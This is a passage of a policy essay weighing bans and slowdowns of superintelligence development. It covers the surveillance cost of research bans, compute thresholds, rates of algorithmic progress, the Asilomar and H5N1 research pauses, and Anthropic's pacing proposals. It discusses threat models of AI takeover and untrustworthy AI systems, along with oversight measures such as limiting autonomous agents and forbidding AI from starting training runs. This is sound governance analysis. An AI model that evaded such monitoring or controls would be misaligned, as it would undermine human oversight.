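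The China Initiative gives some support to the fear of misuse. Its stated target was economic espionage, but Xie and colleagues say it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin, usually for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. This happened in a democracy with independent courts, where public criticism helped to end the programme officially after about four years, although some of its work continued. Researchers in a country without a free press would have less chance of forcing such a change. Their government may already have all the powers in the table, but a treaty would give it a respectable reason to use them.

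The proposed safeguards also conflict with other parts of the treaty. The powers would not stay narrow if the Research Controls division could widen the definition of restricted research. Openness is also difficult because a public restriction draws attention to the secret, as in the hydrogen bomb case.

MIRI's reply has its own weaknesses. Scher and colleagues give no calculation for the figure of one to ten people, and a government might take control of the company first. More importantly, their argument about concentrated power assumes that the builders could control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to do so, and that human extinction is more likely. Extinction would be an even stronger reason for a ban, but that argument depends on different evidence.

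The comparison also depends on how well the ban would work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a few people will use superintelligence to seize lasting power, and that a ban would halve this chance. The ban would reduce the total risk of tyranny only if the new surveillance powers added less than 5 percentage points to it. If hidden projects were hard to find and the ban lowered the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent, the powers would have to add less than 1 point. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk. But the surveillance would be certain from the first day, so the case for accepting it is weak unless inspectors have a good chance of finding serious violations.

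### The benefits a ban would give up

Critics of the American bill emphasise the benefits people would lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake". In its September statement, ITIF (2026) argued that better AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst dangers remained speculative. It did not estimate how large these benefits would be.

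A ban would not stop all medical advances from AI. Casar said the bill would leave some AI development alone and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, which also exempts narrow medical systems. The loss would be the advances that only a more capable general system could make. That loss might be small for a task such as reading X-rays and very large if such a system could do original research on many diseases. The bill's supporters worry about that same ability to do original research.

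ITIF also objects that China would continue developing AI and gain a strategic advantage. Some people in the technology industry raised a similar objection with Casar about a pause without an international agreement. In April, the Free State Foundation (2026) criticised an earlier Sanders bill to pause data centre construction, saying it would let foreign competitors move ahead.

This is a strong objection to a ban in one country. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that China has joined and inspectors can check, though the United States would still give up its lead. Under the Sanders bill, the new AI department would have to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not any had been reached.

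People who work on AI disagree about this tradeoff. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

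Safety research may be the most important benefit at risk. ITIF wants it to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. Scher and colleagues argue that this would not give safety researchers enough time, and that relying on early AI systems to solve the problem would be a gamble because those systems might not be trustworthy.

One suggested condition for ending the ban is that safety researchers have spent years solving safety problems. Under the ban, they could build that track record only on models within the training limit. A method that works on those models might fail on much more capable ones, and nobody could legally train one to find out. Researchers could still make progress on safety by studying existing systems and developing better theory, but governments might never get the evidence they wanted before lifting the ban.

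### If research continued, who would be watched next?

Scher and colleagues' best privacy argument for restricting research is that leaving it unrestricted could eventually be worse for privacy, because inspectors would have to check ever smaller clusters as methods improved.

If the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s fell to a single chip, which costs roughly $31,000, inspectors would have to deal with many small companies, university groups and some individuals. A still lower limit would require monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues write is "certainly not morally desirable". They cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide, and far more people own a computer.

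Closely monitoring 70,000 researchers would be a smaller loss of privacy than inspecting everyone's computer, but governments could avoid those inspections only if the monitoring worked. If a research ban slowed algorithmic improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, home computers would become a concern after 11 to 14 years instead of four or five. That delay is useful, but MIRI expects that the halt might have to last for decades. By the time home computers became a concern, governments would already have the staff, software and legal powers to monitor researchers, which would make it easier to extend the monitoring to everyone else.

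## Would a lighter restriction be enough?

Monitoring tens of thousands of researchers for decades is a heavy demand, especially if the ban might still miss small projects. Scher and colleagues want to restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. Governments could keep the restriction on training runs and drop or soften the one on research. Some ways of doing this would not require monitoring researchers.

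### Tightening the limits on compute instead

The parties could leave research unrestricted and lower the training threshold on a fixed schedule. The treaty would then cover only things inspectors can count, so they would not have to know what any researcher was doing. A tight cap might also slow algorithmic progress by itself if important methods need large experiments. But the parties would need a good estimate of how fast methods were improving, which is among the information Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

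The schedule depends heavily on that estimate. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years. A single H100 could perform that many operations in half a day, and the published experiments behind the original transformer used more than twice as many. If methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the limit after ten years is about 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training would begin under MIRI's draft. Inspectors could probably enforce the higher limit but not the lower one.

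Distributed training would make small clusters more useful. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. A competent adversary might be able to disguise those patterns.

Governments could also let the number of chips shrink by stopping production. But to cancel out a threefold yearly improvement in methods, they would have to remove two-thirds of the world's chips every year. Of about 20 million advanced chips, some 80,000 would be left after five years and about 340 after ten. People would lose most of their access to existing AI models, which MIRI's treaty is meant to preserve. Hidden chips would also make up a growing share of the total, because nobody would be removing them.

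Barnett recommends milder steps, such as keeping chip manufacturing in a few countries and encouraging small customers to rent chips instead of buying them. These steps would keep more chips where inspectors could find them, though they wouldn't reduce the total number.

### Restricting funding, publication or use

A treaty could end the funding and publication of restricted research without making the research itself a crime. Most researchers need a salary and chips, and many want recognition. If work on general-purpose AI provided none of these, many would probably do something else, and the police would have no reason to search anyone's home.

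From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government paused funding for some experiments that might have made influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. That approach suited a field that depended heavily on public grants. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a similar rule would have to cover their spending too. Inspectors would need to see budgets and payrolls, and know enough about each project to tell whether a company was funding forbidden research under another name. A ban on publication would also face the free speech objections that Mark and Scher describe.

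Companies could keep their existing methods secret as well. Scher expects that outsiders would then have to start from published research, which might be several months behind the frontier. This would delay a secret project at the start but give no ongoing assurance that the project had not advanced. Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

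Another option is to let people research whatever they like but allow only known methods in large training runs. Inspectors would review the code of those runs and could ignore everyone else.

Scher proposes the review as an addition to a research ban, though, and it would be much weaker alone. Researchers would keep publishing methods that nobody was allowed to use at scale. If those methods doubled efficiency every year, after ten years they would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 1,000. A government that left the treaty could adopt them all at once, so it could gain more by leaving the longer the treaty had lasted. Anyone running a hidden data centre could use the methods as soon as they were published.

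### How long could a pause last without research controls?

A short pause would allow less time for new methods to accumulate. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said this did not mean pausing AI development in general, and it encouraged work on making existing systems safer and more accurate. The leading laboratories did not pause. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

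To check such a pause, inspectors would need to know only that large training runs had stopped. Methods would keep improving during the pause. In six months, they would become 1.7 times as efficient if efficiency triples each year, 3.2 times if it grows tenfold and 7.7 times if it grows 60-fold. Developers could use all the improvements as soon as the pause ended, so a six-month pause would delay AI progress by less than six months. This shorter delay may be acceptable if the purpose is to fix a particular safety problem.

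Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This view fits the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress better than the slower ones. A tenfold margin lasts about seven months if algorithms improve 60-fold a year, but five years if they improve 1.57-fold a year.

Barnett's other reason for not waiting too long is that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, but it can't withdraw a training method that is already widely known. Even so, Barnett's recommendations for now don't include restrictions on research. They are to track chips, keep their manufacture concentrated, develop ways to monitor them, follow AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy.

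### Would a leaky ban be worth having?

A research ban could be useful even if some people broke it. Scher speculates that criminalisation would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Progress might fall by less than research effort, though, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and those who remain might choose the most promising projects.

One simple way to represent this is to assume that the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor g varies with the square root of effort:

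log g = √E × log 3,

where E is the share of effort that remains and 3 is the factor before the ban. At 10 per cent effort, g is about 1.4. The table compares this with a proportional relation, in which E replaces √E.

| Effort remaining | Yearly factor (square root) | Years until required compute falls tenfold | Yearly factor (proportional) | Years until required compute falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
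| 100 per cent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 2.2 | 3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 10 per cent | 1.4 | 7 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 1 per cent | 1.1 | 21 | 1.01 | 210 |

Nobody knows which relation is more accurate, or whether either would hold after such a large fall in effort. The answer also depends on how fast methods were improving before the restriction. If they had been improving tenfold a year, then under the square-root relation the next tenfold improvement would take about 3 years at 10 per cent effort and 10 years at 1 per cent.

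Even with these uncertainties, the table suggests that an imperfectly enforced ban would be useful. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of the work would make a compute limit last at least three times as long. It would also make the lighter measures more practical. If methods improved by a factor of 1.1 a year, governments could offset the improvement by retiring about a tenth of the world's chips each year instead of two-thirds.

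A rule that only halved research would achieve much less, which is a reason not to rely on funding and publication limits alone. One large violator could also undermine the restriction. If a government with a fifth of the world's research effort secretly carried on, total effort could not fall below 20 per cent of its current level, and under the square-root relation the tenfold fall would take less than five years.

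A single breakthrough could do even more damage. If a new method matched the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving, the rest of a tenfold fall would take one year at 10 per cent effort or three years at 1 per cent, again assuming that the rate of progress falls with the square root of effort. Less research should make such discoveries rarer, but perhaps not rare enough. Suppose researchers at full effort would make one every ten years on average. If the frequency also fell with the square root of effort, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be 47 per cent at 10 per cent effort and 18 per cent at 1 per cent. If the frequency fell in proportion to effort, the chances would be 18 per cent and 2 per cent.

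Automated research could undo the reduction in effort altogether. If AI systems multiplied the work of the remaining researchers by ten, 1 per cent effort would become 10 per cent, and the 21 years would shrink to seven. A hundredfold increase would bring the time back to two years. These figures apply only if the researchers had enough chips for their experiments.

### When biologists agreed to stop

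Biologists have twice paused risky research without a treaty or inspectors. In July 1974, a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The group worried that bacteria might acquire new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses.

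The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at the Asilomar conference replaced it in February 1975 with guidelines that matched safety precautions to risk. Most experiments could resume, some of them only in specially contained laboratories, but scientists agreed to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them within about three years. Nobody inspected laboratories around the world during the pause, so it is hard to know how fully scientists complied. The Soviet weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering in the 1970s.

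The second pause was narrower. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, while other H5N1 research continued. Two teams had already produced viruses that spread more easily and tested them in ferrets. The researchers planned to stop for 60 days but continued the pause for about a year, until several countries had reviewed their safety rules. Journals published both teams' results during that time, so the pause stopped the experiments but did not keep existing knowledge from spreading.

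These cases show that scientists will sometimes give up work they want to do, at least for a while. But the conditions were favourable. The biologists could describe the forbidden experiments fairly precisely, few laboratories were doing them, and the researchers who stopped lost time and perhaps credit, but not a multibillion-dollar business. In 1939, by contrast, one laboratory's refusal defeated Szilard's plan for physicists to stop publishing. A voluntary pause on a few named AI experiments might hold for several months, but Asilomar and H5N1 provide little support for a voluntary ban on most of a field for decades.

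### Slowing down without stopping

Many people who want more time for safety would prefer to slow AI development rather than ban it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means to slow automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Because the letter set no rule to enforce, what inspectors would need to know about research depends on what governments later agree.

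Dario Amodei's proposals are more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

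The November plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed testers could block a model's release or further internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
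- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

None of these rules would stop a person from looking for a better algorithm. The first, second and fifth mainly require evidence about the models, such as test results and security measures. The waiting period comes closest to restricting research. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know when a company had finished training a model, whether the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, and which internal projects were using it.

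Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models but can use it for safety and security work. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is as difficult here as under a ban. Technical checks could help if the company used separate chips for the two kinds of work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, suggests proving which model a group of chips is running. Inspectors could use such a proof to check that the new model was not running on the chips used for capability research.

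Some other limits on automated research would require less judgement. Choussat and Khoja, who favour letting inspectors see nearly everything inside a laboratory, suggest limiting how long AI agents may work alone and monitoring how much compute companies use to run their own models internally. Companies could also forbid AI systems from starting training runs. If companies kept honest logs, inspectors could use them to check compliance without deciding whether a particular idea was dangerous.

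Anthropic's voluntary steps probably would not gain much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and considers a case in which AI becomes extremely dangerous after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks at most. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is closer to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep making progress with older models. Amodei has said the 14-day wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI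 guardrails*.

Pacing is less intrusive at home than a research ban, since nobody would have to track academics or approve their papers. It has less of an advantage between rival states. Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development as to halt it, because each would want proof that the other was slowing down too.

Better algorithms would also make it harder to decide which companies the rules should cover. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leading company's compute could match that company's present models in about a year. If models that capable could automate much of AI research, a law that still covered only frontier companies would let the smaller developer use its own without waiting.
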